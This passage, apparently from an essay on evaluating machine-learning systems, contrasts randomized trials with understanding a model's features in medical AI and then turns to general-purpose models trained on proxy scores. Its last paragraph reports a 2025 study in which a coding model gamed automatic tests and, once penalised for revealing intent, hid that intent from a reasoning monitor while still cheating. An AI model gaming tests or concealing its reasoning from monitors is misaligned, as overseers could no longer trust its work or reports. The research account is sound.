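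Similar clinics can rely on the trial, instead of an explanation of the network's features, to decide whether to use this system. The trial tested the radiologists and the software together, so its results reflect any tendency of the radiologists to trust the software too much. Because women were randomly assigned to AI, the comparison avoids the problem that made asthma look protective. LeCun had this kind of evidence in mind in 2017 when he compared machine learning with drug trials.

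A trial can't show how the system would perform with different scanners, in a different population or after a software update. People who know what the network relies on have a better idea of which changes would require a new trial. An average result can also hide harm to a small group. If a new policy for pneumonia prevented 20 deaths among 930 patients without asthma and caused ten among 70 patients with it, the trial would show ten fewer deaths overall. Researchers could look at patients with asthma separately, but only if they thought to and had enough of them.

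Some trials would also be unethical. No hospital should send home a random selection of pneumonia patients with asthma to find out how many die. The Swedish researchers could run their trial because they had good reason to think women in both groups would get adequate screening. When a mistake could kill people before anyone noticed it, someone has to check the model for dangerous patterns before it affects patients.

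### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are even further from the cases Kuusela had in mind. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of a text, and the population minimiser of that loss gives the probability of every possible continuation. They then train the models to get high scores from human raters, other models or automatic tests. These scores stand in for behaviour that nobody has written as a formula, such as honesty or writing software that works. Even someone who knew exactly which behaviour would score highest could not conclude that it was the behaviour people wanted, so the main premise of the argument from the loss no longer holds.

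*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write programs, rewarding it when the programs passed automatic tests. The model learned to exploit flaws in the testing system, for instance by ending a program before all the tests had run, and got the reward without solving the task. A second model that read the first model's written reasoning caught far more of this cheating than one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.
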